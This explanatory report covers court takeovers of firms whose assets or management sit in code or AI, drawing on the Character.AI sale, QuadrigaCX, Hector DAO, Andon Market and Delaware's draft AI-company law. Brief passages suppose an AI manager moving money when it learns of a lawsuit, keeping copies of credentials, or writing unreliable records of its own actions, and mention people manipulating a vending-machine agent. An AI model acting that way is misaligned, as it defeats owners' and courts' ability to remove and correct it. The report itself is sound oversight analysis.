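Disney offered Character.AI $20 million for a perpetual license to its technology and some legal claims. Because the license is nonexclusive, Character.AI could still sell the app, the brand and the models to another buyer. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed on November 13, opened the bidding for those assets with an offer of $10 million. The judge, Brendan Shannon, accepted it as the opening bid only on condition that Character.AI reveal who was behind it. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to Harrison Dupré (2026),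 in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction on December 1 with a bid of more than $32 million, and Disney won its license at the original price. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part of the Smirks and Pangs bid at $24.7 million, about equal to three months of the company's losses. Neither sale is final. The judge will consider both on December 7 and 8, and the company hopes to close them around December 31, according to its *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

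The platform sale includes 58 contracts for servers and AI infrastructure, The News International reports. To transfer them under section 365, the company has to cure any defaults and the buyer has to show that it can pay. Since Delaware courts use the hypothetical test, a supplier whose contract is a nonexclusive license could refuse the transfer. But orders approving such sales often treat a supplier that received notice and did not object as having consented.

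### The staff had already left

Bankruptcy rules cannot make employees stay. Google hired Character.AI's founders in 2024, in a deal valued at $2.7 billion (Siegler, 2026, *A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room*). In September 2026, weeks before the filing, Disney hired the chief executive, Karandeep Anand, and many of his engineers. In all, 66 of the company's 86 employees went to Disney, which expects to pay them $180 million over three years (Stenlund, 2026, *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*), nine times what it offered for the license.

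State attorneys general objected that the departures put other bidders at a disadvantage, because those bidders would be buying a platform without most of the people who understood it. Judge Shannon let the sale process go ahead on October 30 but did not approve the releases from legal claims that Disney and the former employees had negotiated. He left those for a possible later decision.

An AI-run firm would have fewer people to lose. Its expertise might instead be in an adapted model and the instructions that guide it. If the firm holds these, a new manager can copy them and keep the expertise even if staff resign. If a model provider holds them, it could remove them faster than another company could hire away a firm's staff.

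### Who gets the chats

The Bankruptcy Code restricts the sale of personal information if the firm's privacy policy prohibited such transfers on the day the firm filed for bankruptcy. The sale must then either comply with the policy or go through a review, in which a consumer privacy ombudsman can advise the judge on what customers could lose and on less harmful alternatives. The judge must also consider whether the sale would break other laws.

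Character.AI's privacy policy allowed user data to be transferred if someone bought the company, but the U.S. trustee's office called the policy "ambiguous" (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*). The company had updated it on July 1, while already looking for a buyer. The office wanted the earlier versions on the record, along with an account of how the company had told users about the changes. The law applies the policy in force on the date of the bankruptcy filing, so a firm that expects bankruptcy could otherwise loosen its promises before it files.

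The office also quoted a chatbot that had assured users their conversations would not be shared without permission. That conflict could be much worse at an AI-run firm, where the software might have made individual promises to thousands of customers. A new manager would have to search the software's messages for these promises, and a court might have to decide which ones bind the firm.

A bankruptcy judge ordered an ombudsman to review the proposed sale of the Character.AI platform, according to Idaho's attorney general in Cedar News' *Bankruptcy court appoints privacy watchdog to review proposed Character.AI sale* (2026). Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale as proposed. According to Duncan's *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), they objected that it included chats from more than 21 million American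 accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors, and that the buyer would not have to honor requests to delete data.

The contract for the $10 million opening bid called for a court order moving Character.AI users' chats without anyone's further consent and protecting the buyer from claims over past conversations. Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that Character.AI's own privacy assurances would lapse at closing. The company now promises that the buyer will not receive accounts or data of users under 18. It says adult users' data will move only so that they can keep their accounts and chat histories, and that the buyer will maintain Character.AI's privacy standards. Judge Shannon can make these promises enforceable by writing them into the sale order, but the opening contract also required that the order impose no duties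 the buyer had not accepted.

The price more than tripled at auction, even though the final terms exclude about a tenth of the American accounts. A rival bidder, Immersive Holdings, probably caused much of the increase, but the result suggests that protecting the most sensitive data does not have to ruin a sale.

These privacy rules apply only in bankruptcy. A receivership judge could appoint a similar adviser, but no federal statute provides for one, so customers would depend on the judge, a regulator or a state attorney general to raise privacy concerns. Under an asset freeze alone, nobody is allowed to sell the data, but the cloud company might delete it if the hosting bill goes unpaid for long enough.

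## Assets held by passwords, keys and code

A court-appointed manager cannot perform the firm's contracts or protect its customer data without access to its accounts. The court order gives the manager the legal right to that access immediately, but the manager still has to obtain the passwords.

A court can immediately transfer legal title (ownership that a court will recognize), or leave title with the company and let a receiver exercise it. Practical control can take longer. A locksmith can make the receiver a new key to a delivery van, but nobody can recreate the private key to a cryptocurrency holding. The network rejects any transfer made without that key, and it has no head office where a receiver could present a court order. Legal authority alone therefore did not protect FTX's coins from thieves.

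### Who can hand the property over

Suppose the caterer has $60,000 in the bank, its bookings in a cloud account, $20,000 of cryptocurrency that only the old manager can move, and $10,000 in a smart contract. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold money and release it under fixed rules. This one will pay a wine importer once both sides confirm a delivery, or refund the caterer on June 30 if they haven't. The receiver has the caterer's legal rights in all of this property but needs a different way to take control of each part.

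| Asset | Who can hand it over | What the receiver does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank deposits and accounts at a cryptocurrency exchange | The bank or exchange | Sends the order and asks for the balance | Nobody tells the receiver that the account exists |
| Cloud accounts and domain names | The provider | Proves authority and asks for new login details | The provider is slow, or cannot decrypt the files |
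| Self-held cryptocurrency | Whoever has the private key | Gets the key and moves the coins to a new wallet | The key is lost, or someone else has a copy |
| Funds locked in a smart contract | Nobody, until the program's conditions are met | Meets the conditions or waits | A flaw in the program lets a thief take the money |

Coins in an exchange account are like bank deposits because the exchange has the private keys and can obey a judge. If the caterer's manager keeps the key instead, the judge can only put pressure on the manager. Even a manager who surrenders the key may have kept a copy, so the receiver has to move the coins promptly.

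Some smart contracts give a named person the power to pause or change them, and a receiver can look for that person, but others cannot be changed. *Bankrupt Crypto Organizations* (Bruce, Odinet and Tosato, 2026) describes how Ribbon DAO raised about $3 million in 2022 by selling bonds through Porter Finance. Porter closed its bond business weeks later, but its founder said that the program would still handle repayment without Porter's staff. The same permanence would presumably stop a receiver from taking back Ribbon's collateral early. The caterer's receiver has a further problem, because the June refund will go to the wallet that the old manager controls.

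### QuadrigaCX: lost keys and invented balances

From 2016, Gerald Cotten had sole control of QuadrigaCX, once Canada's largest cryptocurrency exchange. In January 2019 the company announced that he had died in India the month before, and many people assumed that his death had made customers' coins inaccessible. A Nova Scotia court gave the exchange protection from its creditors on February 5 and appointed the accounting firm EY to monitor it. EY became its bankruptcy trustee in April.

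According to the Ontario Securities Commission's *QuadrigaCX*, a staff review whose findings no court has tested, most of the shortfall came from fraud rather than lost keys, so a trustee with every password would still have found most of the money gone. Cotten opened accounts under false names, credited them with money and coins that did not exist, and used them to trade with his customers. When prices moved against him, he covered the losses with other customers' deposits.

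The exchange owed more than 76,000 customers about C$215 million. The Ontario Securities Commission's *Where did the funds go* divides that sum as follows:

| What happened to it | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| EY recovered or identified it | C$46 million |
| Cotten lost it trading on QuadrigaCX | C$115 million |
| Cotten lost it trading on other exchanges | C$28 million |
| Cotten spent it on living and travel | C$2 million |
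| Operating losses | C$1 million |
| Unexplained | C$23 million |

About 95 percent of the recovery came from people and institutions that could simply hand it over. The bank CIBC had frozen C$25 million in 2018 and released it after Cotten's death. A contractor held C$6 million in bank drafts that he had been unable to deposit, and payment processors held C$600,000. Cotten's widow, Jennifer Robertson, returned property that EY expected to be worth C$12 million.

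Code and keys did cause some losses. A programming error cost the exchange more than 67,000 ether, which the commission counted as a C$10 million loss. On the day after the court order, more than 100 bitcoin went by mistake into wallets whose keys EY could not find. CoinDesk's *Bankrupt Crypto Exchange QuadrigaCX Will Start Interim Distribution for Some Users* (2023) blames EY for the transfer, but Miller Thomson (2025), the customers' law firm, says QuadrigaCX made it. In December 2022 somebody moved the coins without EY's permission. A receiver therefore cannot assume that a wallet is safe just because the firm has lost the key.

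Keeping control of a domain name is also worthwhile, even after the business has closed. In February 2021 an imitation of the QuadrigaCX site appeared at the exchange's own web address. Miller Thomson told customers to change their passwords if they had tried to log in, and warned that whoever ran the site might be able to send email from QuadrigaCX addresses.

Customers waited more than four years for any money. EY's *Notice to Creditors* (2023) announced a first payment of about 13 cents on the dollar, or C$39.7 million on accepted claims of C$303.2 million. The claims exceed the commission's C$215 million partly because they include C$11.8 million in taxes, and probably also because the court valued coins at mid-April 2019 prices, after the market had risen. The tax audit was the last major obstacle to payment. Miller Thomson's updates through April 2025 mention no final payment.

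### Hector DAO: the people with the keys asked for receivers

The members of a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) govern it by voting with digital tokens, and smart contracts carry out some of its decisions. More than 20,000 DAOs manage over $20 billion, according to Bruce and colleagues. Hector DAO began in 2021. Investors bought its HEC tokens with other cryptocurrencies, which went into a shared treasury. Teams of people ran its projects, and a company, Hector Enterprise Inc., handled its business outside the blockchain.

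Hector Network's treasury fell from about $100 million to $16 million. DL News' *How Hector Network investors are clawing back $9m after 'rage quit'* attributes most of the fall to six-figure salaries for the project team, while Bruce and colleagues emphasize hacks, poor investments and the 2022 market crash. The members voted in 2023 to dissolve the project. The team agreed to pay out the treasury only after it lost another $8 million in the failure of Multichain, a service for moving assets between blockchains. In January 2024 a hacker compromised the smart contract meant to pay the members and stole $2.7 million, according to Serle Court (2024).

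One member, Newton AC/DC Fund, sued in a New Jersey federal court on February 7, 2024, and asked for an emergency order to secure the treasury. The court refused, according to the receivers. On February 16 Hector Enterprise and the DAO's liquidation committee applied for a receivership in the British Virgin Islands (BVI), where the court appointed James Drury and Paul Pretlove of the advisory firm Interpath. Soverall (2024) explains in *Landmark Legal Ruling* that their appointment covered everything that anyone held for Hector DAO, including the contents of a crypto wallet.

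On February 19, the date of the court order, $9.3 million moved from Hector's known treasury wallet to a new one. Any payment from the new wallet needs signatures from three people, all Interpath employees. The receivers also removed the former signers from the old wallet and took over the project's social media channels. They gained control of the treasury three days after the application. Ray's team at FTX took about twice as long to get just a first large batch of coins into safe storage.

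The comparison makes Hector look better than it should, because Hector had far less property and kept most of it in one place. More importantly, the people who could move the money had asked for the receivership. If they had refused to move it, the order would have given Drury and Pretlove a legal right to $9.3 million but no way to get it.

That cooperation also made some members suspicious, because they accused Hector's leaders of mismanagement and possible involvement in the thefts. One investor, known online as Bitfriend, told other members that the law firm Harneys had represented Hector DAO and now represented the receivers, DL News reported. Interpath replied in its *Receiver Update* (2024) that Harneys had only prepared the court application for Hector Enterprise and had never acted for the project's managers. It added that the decision to appoint receivers came before anyone knew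 of the American lawsuit, though the lawsuit made the appointment urgent.

### Recognition in the United States

On June 17, 2024, the receivers asked the bankruptcy court in New Jersey to recognize the BVI case under Chapter 15. They wanted to stop lawsuits against Hector DAO, its managers and its liquidation committee. Members blamed the managers and the committee, among others, for the losses. The receivers also had leads to suspects in the United States and wanted to use bankruptcy's disclosure rules to investigate earlier transactions.

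On July 15, Judge Michael Kaplan recognized the receivership as a "foreign main proceeding", a status that automatically halts most lawsuits against the debtor and its American property. Brown Rudnick (2024), the receivers' American law firm, calls this the first American bankruptcy case with a DAO as the debtor.

Lawyers disagree about whether a DAO could itself file for bankruptcy in the United States. Bloomberg Government's *How Hector DAO’s Bankruptcy Case Is Shaping the Future of DeFi* (2024) argues that a DAO typically can't, because it has no formal legal identity. Bruce and colleagues think many could, since the Bankruptcy Code covers partnerships and unincorporated associations and courts have read its definitions broadly. The Hector ruling doesn't settle this, because the receivers already had authority from a BVI court and Judge Kaplan only had to decide whether to recognize that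 case.

### Paying members whom nobody could name

The receivers had no register of members and no email addresses or telephone numbers for them. *Innovation vs. Insolvency* (Demo, Drury and colleagues, 2025), slides for a panel that included the receiver James Drury, describes how the receivers worked around this. They used the blockchain's permanent record to see how many HEC tokens each wallet had held on July 14, 2023. To claim a share, a member had to sign a message with the wallet. This proved that the person controlled the wallet without revealing its private key, as a guide from Interpath (2024) explains.

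Members also had to prove their identity, partly through facial recognition, and the receivers screened their wallets for links to money laundering and sanctions. Members then had to send their HEC tokens to the receivers. Some first had to unlock tokens from another program, using a guide another member had written. The receivers judged that the hacked payment contract was not worth repairing and planned to pay members directly in stablecoins, which track the value of a currency such as the dollar. They also let members vote online on the direction of the receivership, instead of using the usual creditors' committee.

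On April 9, 2024, the BVI court made the appointment final and authorized a distribution, subject to its approval of the plan. By early August the receivers were preparing payments, but around 40 percent of the wallets that had passed the identity checks had not submitted their tokens. In October Pretlove's résumé still listed more than $10 million in assets and more than 3,600 wallets eligible for payment. No final total appears to be public, so the case is much better evidence of how fast a receiver can secure a treasury than of how much members get back.

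### A bankruptcy court written as code

Bruce and colleagues argue that the basic principles of DAOs conflict with those of court-supervised insolvency. A DAO spreads decisions among many people, who often use false names, and leaves as much as possible to code. Bankruptcy requires somebody with authority to sign the petition, vouch for the firm's records under penalty of perjury and answer creditors' questions under oath. The firm must normally publish its members' names and addresses. It also has to decide quickly on loans, contracts and sales, while a token vote may require a notice period and a minimum turnout. A DAO that wants bankruptcy protection would therefore probably have to put a few people in charge, and its most committed members might refuse.

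They expect the conflict to ease as DAOs grow, because complex businesses tend to acquire managers. Hector could act quickly because it already had a leadership team. Its receivers even cited public disclosure as an advantage of bankruptcy, although anonymity is one of the attractions of a DAO. Creditors who meet the usual requirements can also force a DAO into bankruptcy. If a court treats the DAO as a general partnership, some of its members could do the same.

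As a thought experiment, Bruce and colleagues design an alternative called BrokeDAO, a DAO that would handle the insolvencies of other DAOs. Members of a failing DAO could vote to give it their treasury, or the DAO's code could transfer the treasury automatically when certain conditions were met. They imagine three versions:

- The simplest would sell the assets and pay creditors in a fixed order.
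- A second version would also settle disputes and look for fraud in blockchain records. It would copy Kleros, an existing arbitration service in which jurors stake tokens on a case and earn more if they vote with the majority.
- The most ambitious version would try to rescue the DAO. It could stop members from withdrawing their money, reward those who cooperated with extra votes or earlier payment, and adjust repayments automatically as revenue rose or fell.

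The design's main weakness is that BrokeDAO could not compel anyone outside the blockchain. It could reduce the voting rights of a member who sued, but an unpaid landlord or an injured customer would have little reason to accept tokens instead of going to court. It could spot a suspicious transfer but would have no legal power to reverse it. Kleros's method is also flawed, because a juror who wants to be paid has to predict the majority's view, which may be wrong. Bruce and colleagues do not claim that BrokeDAO would work better than bankruptcy, and they expect it to suit only small groups with similar members and no business outside the blockchain.

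CityDAO, which had bought forty acres in Wyoming for a planned city, came close to those conditions. It voted to liquidate in 2024 and did not need bankruptcy, apparently because it had few debts and its members all had similar claims. But its proposals to return members' money barely mentioned the land, which no smart contract can sell by itself.

BrokeDAO would be even less suitable for an AI-run caterer, whose staff, landlord and customers all have claims outside the blockchain. An automatic transfer could still be useful. A firm could write its smart contracts to send its money to a named custodian if a court removes the AI manager. But somebody would have to tell the program about the court's decision, and that person could trigger the transfer falsely.

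### When software has the credentials

A DAO resembles an AI-run firm because code carries out some of its decisions and nobody may have the authority of an ordinary chief executive. But a DAO has human voters, and usually a few people who do much of the work. In a Hong Kong dispute over Mantra DAO, included with the slides from Demo and colleagues, the people running the project argued that its token holders had ultimate power. But in April 2023 the judge ordered four of the people running it to disclose the project's financial spreadsheets. American courts have treated DAOs without a formal structure as general partnerships, which can make members personally liable for the debts. Creditors of an ownerless AI-run firm might find nobody who is personally liable.

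An AI manager might also hold the passwords and private keys. In one respect, this is easier for a receiver than if a human manager had memorized them, because software's credentials have to be stored on a computer or signing device, and a judge can order whoever has that equipment to preserve it. However, the credentials may be encrypted, and the AI system may have stored copies with several companies. As with a human manager, the receiver should move the property and replace the credentials rather than rely on the old system to delete its copies.

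This problem is best solved before anyone needs a receiver. An AI-run firm could keep most of its money in banks and with licensed custodians, which obey court orders, and a lender could make this a condition of a loan. The firm could keep any cryptocurrency it holds itself in a wallet that requires two signatures out of three, with the AI system, the owner and an independent custodian each holding one key. The AI could then not make payments without a human's approval, and the owner and custodian could move the coins without the AI. This would slow routine payments, so the firm might keep a small balance that the AI could spend alone.

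The firm should also give someone outside the AI system an up-to-date list of its accounts, wallets, smart contracts and domain names. Ray had no such list at FTX.

If a firm has taken none of these precautions, a receiver may have legal title to coins that only the old software can move. That title still has some value. Most blockchains are public, so the receiver can watch the coins and warn exchanges about them. If the coins reach an exchange that obeys court orders, the receiver can ask a judge to order them frozen and returned. Interpath treated Hector's right to recover the stolen $2.7 million as an asset and began tracing the money soon after its appointment.

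## Replacing the manager of an AI-run company

A receiver who has secured an AI-run firm's accounts and keys still needs someone to immediately take over ordering stock, setting prices and answering customers. At a shop in San Francisco, software already does much of this work. A draft law in Delaware has rules for when such a firm loses its AI manager.

### Andon Market

Andon Market opened in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district in April 2026. Andon Labs, a startup that tests how AI systems behave in real businesses, signed a three-year lease and handed the space to an AI agent called Luna to "do whatever it wanted with it", according to Blooloop's *Andon Market*. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the founders gave Luna $100,000 and told it to make a profit.

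Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that Luna hires staff, manages the stock and deals with suppliers. Luna also chooses the products and sets their prices. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) compares its role to a chief executive's. Fortune reports that Andon Labs builds its businesses from several agents. A lead agent makes the main decisions, while sub-agents handle purchasing, customer messages and logistics.

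People do the physical work. Luna advertised for staff, interviewed applicants and hired two full-time workers. Felix Johnson, the store lead, greets customers and restocks the shelves. Andon Market's website calls the shop "AI-owned" and gives Luna the title of owner, but American law does not let software own property. Andon Labs holds the lease and employs the staff.

The early results were mixed. Luna found its own employees, but it made mistakes in their schedules and placed large orders that the shop didn't need. It predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Reports from the first month give no sales figures, so they don't show whether Luna runs the shop well. In an earlier experiment, Andon Labs and the AI company Anthropic put an AI agent in charge of a vending machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, and people quickly manipulated it, according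 to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026).

Replacing Luna would probably be easy. The founders could switch it off without going to court, and the staff could open the shop the next day. The staff might not know which deliveries were coming or what Luna had promised suppliers, but they could phone the suppliers and ask. Replacing the manager would be harder at a firm with no cooperative company behind it, or at one whose software makes thousands of decisions a day.

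### What the Delaware draft would allow

Delaware's proposal began with a resolution that Governor Matt Meyer signed in July 2025, according to Delaware News' *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative* (2025). It called for a "sandbox", a program in which companies test new technology under state supervision, often with some rules waived. Government Technology's *Delaware AI Commission Approves Creating Agentic AI Sandbox* reports that the state's AI Commission later approved the plan and made corporate governance its first subject.

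The Delaware House of Representatives' draft bill is dated June 2, 2026. On November 19, Quinn's (2026) *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* reported that nobody had introduced it. Lawmakers are expected to consider it when they return in January, according to WHYY's *Legal experts question who's liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea*. The bill needs the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house to pass because it would impose a tax and fees.

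An AIC would have a single member, who owns it, and an AI agent as its manager. The member would have to put in enough cash to start the business safely and add more whenever the company falls below the required level. The AI would then run the business without routine human supervision.

The sandbox would be narrower than most descriptions suggest. A human could in principle be a member of an AIC, but only an entity organized in Delaware can apply, so every AIC in the program would belong to another company or similar body. An AIC could test its business only with a "counterparty", which the draft defines as an entity and not an individual. Read literally, this definition excludes Andon Market, which sells to shoppers, and a caterer that serves weddings. The sandbox would suit an AI-run wholesaler that buys from factories and sells to shops. Each test could last up to 24 months.

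### Thirty days without an AI manager

The draft has no express procedure for dismissing an AI manager, but the member can presumably replace it, since the member appoints the manager and can change its "structure, abilities, and training". Under section 81-301(d), the member must run the business itself between managers and name a new AI agent within 30 days. A founder cannot change this rule in the company's operating agreement.

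Suppose the AI-run wholesaler belongs to a small Delaware company with one human owner, who switches off the AI on June 1. From then on the owner, acting for that company, has legal authority to pay suppliers, instruct staff and sign contracts. If the owner also has the passwords, a human could be in control within hours, with no judge involved.

The member must name a new AI by July 1. If it doesn't, a creditor, Delaware's secretary of state or its attorney general can ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve the company, because 30 straight days without an AI agent is one of the listed causes for dissolution. The judge doesn't have to dissolve the company and could give the member more time.

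In the meantime, the wholesaler's bank, if it is careful, may ask for proof that the AI has been dismissed. Under the draft, membership alone does not make anyone the company's agent, and the member's authority to run the business depends on the company having no manager. The member would already have to document its own actions in signed records, and the bank could ask for the one that records the dismissal.

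Running the business also exposes the member to more risk. The draft protects a member from the company's debts but not from liability for the member's own conduct, and the member owes the company duties of loyalty and care. An investor who never intended to manage a wholesaler might therefore appoint the first available AI. The draft requires a "new" agent but doesn't define "new", so a member could argue that the same model with different instructions qualifies. To keep a dishonest system out, a judge would have to name it in the order, along with any copies or modified versions.

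### When cooperation ends the company

Section 81-401(c) automatically ends a person's membership if that person asks for a trustee or receiver, agrees to one, or "acquiesces" when someone else requests one. Under section 81-601(a)(3), an AIC without a member dissolves.

The drafters probably had the member's own insolvency in mind. Delaware's ordinary LLC statute limits a similar rule to a receiver for the member or the member's property, but the AIC draft omits that limit. A member who agreed to a receiver for the AIC itself could therefore lose its membership and so dissolve the company the receiver was supposed to rescue.

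This would punish cooperation, which made the fastest takeovers possible. Sam Bankman-Fried signed FTX over to John J. Ray III, the defendants in StraightPath negotiated the terms of their receivership, and Hector DAO's leaders asked for receivers. An AIC's member who negotiated or requested a receivership might end the company, while one who fought the appointment would keep its membership. Even a member who didn't object might have "acquiesced". Signing control over to a new human chief executive, as Bankman-Fried did, would avoid the word "receiver", but it would conflict with the requirement that an AI manage the company.

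Finding a replacement member would be difficult. An ordinary Delaware LLC normally has 90 days to admit a new member after losing its last one. The AIC draft has no such period, and its main procedure for adding a member is a transfer from the existing one. The operating agreement also could not remove the loss of the last member as a ground for dissolution.

Limiting the rule to receivers and trustees for the member's own property would fix the problem and add only a few words to the draft. Until the draft is changed, a cooperative member's lawyer would probably advise it to oppose the appointment formally while handing over the passwords, or to arrange a sale of its interest first.

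### Can a court install a human manager?

The draft lets a court appoint a receiver for two purposes. Under section 81-602(e), the Court of Chancery can appoint one, for cause, to wind up the company. Under section 81-503(c), a court can appoint one with power to find out what money the company could pay its member, so that the member's creditors can collect it. Neither section expressly allows a receiver to run a company that is meant to stay in business.

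A creditor who wanted such a receiver could rely on section 81-601(b), which lets the court order "a remedy other than dissolution" when someone applies to dissolve an AIC for cause. The section doesn't list the possible remedies. The creditor could also cite section 81-105, under which general principles of law and equity fill gaps in the statute unless they conflict with it. Courts of equity appointed receivers long before statutes provided for them.

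The company would answer that the drafters provided for receivers only for two narrow tasks, and would have provided for other uses if they had wanted them. It would add that an AIC exists to have an AI manager. Going more than 30 days without an AI agent is a cause for dissolution, and a human receiver who stayed for six months would leave the company without one for far longer than that.

The creditor's argument looks stronger if the appointment is short. The draft bill allows human management for up to 30 days, and a receiver could use that time to secure the property and supervise the choice of a new AI. For a longer appointment, the judge might let the receiver keep an AI agent in office with very limited powers. No court can settle the question while the bill is still a draft.

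| Route | Basis | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Order the member to replace the AI | The member's duty to run the firm and name a new manager | The member may be absent or may have caused the trouble |
| Appoint a receiver to run the company | The power to order another remedy, and general equity | No express authority, and the 30-day limit |
| Dissolve the company and appoint a receiver | Express authority to appoint one for winding up | The company ends, though its business can be sold |
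| Use a federal receiver or bankruptcy trustee | Federal law | The applicant must meet the federal tests |

Dissolving the AIC and then appointing a receiver has the firmest basis, and it could save much of the business. Since a dissolved AIC may keep trading for a while, the receiver could fill the wholesaler's orders, look for a buyer and sell the stock, brand and contracts together. Many railroad receiverships ended in a similar sale. The buyer could be an ordinary company with human managers, so the 30-day rule would no longer matter.

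Delaware cannot take away the powers of federal courts. The SEC could still ask a federal judge for a receiver if an AIC defrauded investors, and creditors could still try to force an insolvent AIC into bankruptcy. The Bankruptcy Code would give a Chapter 11 trustee authority to run the business.

Section 81-702 lets only the member sue in the AIC's name. This could also hinder any receiver's attempt to claw back money, especially if the member received it. The receiver would want an order transferring the member's right to sue or allowing the receiver to sue in the receiver's own name. The draft's sponsors describe the rule differently in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026), where they write that the company would sue "at the agent's direction".

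They also write that officials could ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve an AIC. The draft goes further by letting the Sandbox Administrator, who is the secretary of state or someone the secretary chooses, order immediate dissolution on reasonable grounds to believe that the participant had broken the law, acted outside the company's purpose or harmed the state's interests. The participant could appeal to the committee that oversees the sandbox but could not then appeal to a court. The judge in DEBT Box could undo a takeover that rested on false statements, but a court might be unable to undo a mistaken dissolution order under the draft. The draft also doesn't expressly give the administrator the milder power to put a person in charge.

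### Records, shutdown and wind-down plans

Other parts of the Delaware House of Representatives draft would make a new manager's work easier. The AI manager must document every action in a signed record. For companies in the sandbox, "record" includes all of the AI's inputs and outputs, and the participant must keep business records for at least two years after leaving the program. The operating agreement must also summarize how the AI is built, what it can do and how its developers trained it.

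A receiver at the AI-run wholesaler could search these records for unpaid bills, promised discounts and orders in transit. But a receiver, unlike the member, has no express right to see the company's records, so the appointing order should grant one. The draft also doesn't require a list of accounts, passwords and keys, the information Ray needed most in his first days at FTX. And since the AI would write the records of its own actions, a receiver should check them against bank statements.

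Creditors would have less access, because the draft exempts companies' submissions to the sandbox's regulators from Delaware's public-records law. A supplier who suspected trouble would have to complain to an official, or sue and ask for the records in court.

Applicants must swear that they have the "technical and operational ability to terminate" their AI agent and describe emergency measures for stopping unauthorized activity. The sworn statement helps a receiver by identifying a human organization that is supposed to be able to switch the AI off. The draft doesn't require a test, however, so the shutdown may not work. Switching off the AI could also stop the business unless someone else can already use its accounts and tools.

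Wind-down plans cover part of that problem. Each applicant must explain how it would fulfill or transfer its obligations if officials suspended the test. For the AI-run wholesaler, a useful plan would list its customers, a competitor willing to take over deliveries and the people who can release the stock from the warehouse. A receiver could start with that list even if the aim was to keep the company going. Regulators could make the plans more useful by also asking for a version in which the business continues under a human.

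The capital rules might help pay for a takeover. The member owes the company any contribution needed to keep it adequately capitalized, and a creditor can enforce that duty on the company's behalf. Creditors could use this money to fund wages and hosting while a new manager takes over, but the right to demand it is worth little if the member is a company with no assets.

The rules for serving legal papers could make a surprise takeover harder. Every AIC needs a registered agent, a business in Delaware that accepts legal papers for it. The agent must forward them to the company and to the member's human representative, and it must have instructions for notifying the AI. The AI could therefore learn of a lawsuit as soon as its opponents served the papers. A receiver who feared that the AI would move money should get the bank to block its access first.

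### The case for AICs and the case against

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that a ban on AI-run companies would probably fail and that the business would move offshore or onto anonymous computer networks. They say a registered company gives people who suffer harm someone to sue and puts capital behind its liabilities. Companies in the sandbox would have to tell customers that the test is temporary and where they can complain. Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate-governance center at the University of Delaware, told WHYY that the state would be "irresponsible to ignore this", given how many companies it registers.

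The sponsors also have interests in the outcome. Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez's office would run the sandbox, and John Nay heads Norm Ai, which leads the partnership developing it. The Department of State declined to tell WHYY whether the state was paying Norm Ai. Patibanda-Sanchez has pointed to the formation fees that AICs could bring in, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Corporate taxes and fees already supply about a third of Delaware's revenue.

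Most critics have focused on liability. James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the U.S. House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Meyer on October 26, 2026, asking for safety assessments and details of the industry's involvement. He warned that his investigation could lead to federal limits on state AI programs. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, has called the protection for members too generous. Christopher Bruner, a law professor at the University of Georgia, told WHYY that there was "no overarching regulatory plan" for the consequences. Patibanda-Sanchez has replied that the aim is to define where liability falls, not to shield anyone from it.

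A member would still be liable for using an AIC to commit fraud or willfully break the law, or for letting it do business that the member should have known was outside its stated purpose. But a member could avoid liability for a large loss caused by software that stayed within that purpose, provided the company had enough capital when the harm occurred. A member protected in this way has less reason to watch the AI and may be slower to remove it.

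LoPucki raises a more basic objection in *Algorithmic Entities*. He argues that legal identities would help software without human controllers hide what it is, do business and build up wealth, and that such entities would have their greatest advantage in crime. He also expects bans to fail, because states compete for company registrations and a company can easily move to a more permissive state. The sponsors agree that a ban would be hard to enforce, but conclude that governments should register and supervise AI-run companies.

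The draft answers some of LoPucki's concerns. An AIC must have "AIC" or "Artificial Intelligence Company" in its name, a member, and a human contact for its registered agent, and it cannot own another AIC. But its member can be an ordinary LLC, and on Bayern's theory an LLC can exist with no human owner. The sandbox committee could check who was behind an applicant and reject one whose member was such an LLC. However, a criminal who wanted to hide an AI-run company would probably not apply, so the firms most likely to need a forced takeover might be those that never used the new law.

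Three other scholars, Yonathan Arbel, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, have proposed a related form called the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. AI systems would run it and humans would own it, and it would hold property, make contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. It would help a receiver mainly by providing a defined set of property and an identifiable owner. The receiver would still need a replacement for the AI, which a company form alone cannot supply.

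### Keeping the business going

After the old AI is removed as manager, a new human manager can have people make the decisions it used to make, install a different model, or keep the old AI with less authority. No AI-run firm is known to have tried any of these under court supervision, so this comparison is based on the nature of the work.

Suppose the AI at the wholesaler made 400 small decisions a day, such as reordering stock, changing prices and answering customers. If a person needs three minutes for each, the work takes 20 hours a day. At $40 an hour that costs $800 a day, so a business operating five days a week would have to earn at least $4,000 a week before management costs to afford it.

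A sensible manager would first cut the number of decisions, for example by fixing prices for a month and declining unusual orders. If only 100 decisions a day mattered, one person could make them in five hours. That would be easy at Andon Market, where people already staff the shop, but impossible for a trading firm whose profit depends on reacting in seconds. The main risks of relying on people are delay and mistakes by staff who have never seen how the business works. Under the Delaware draft, someone could also apply to dissolve an AIC after it had gone 30 days without an AI.

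A different model could handle the full volume of work, and the draft includes this solution. Opening an account with another provider is quick, but the new model also needs the company's records, access to its tools and clear instructions. The new manager could test the model by giving it the decisions the company faced last month, without showing it what was decided, and comparing its choices with what happened. The model could then run for a week with a person approving anything expensive.

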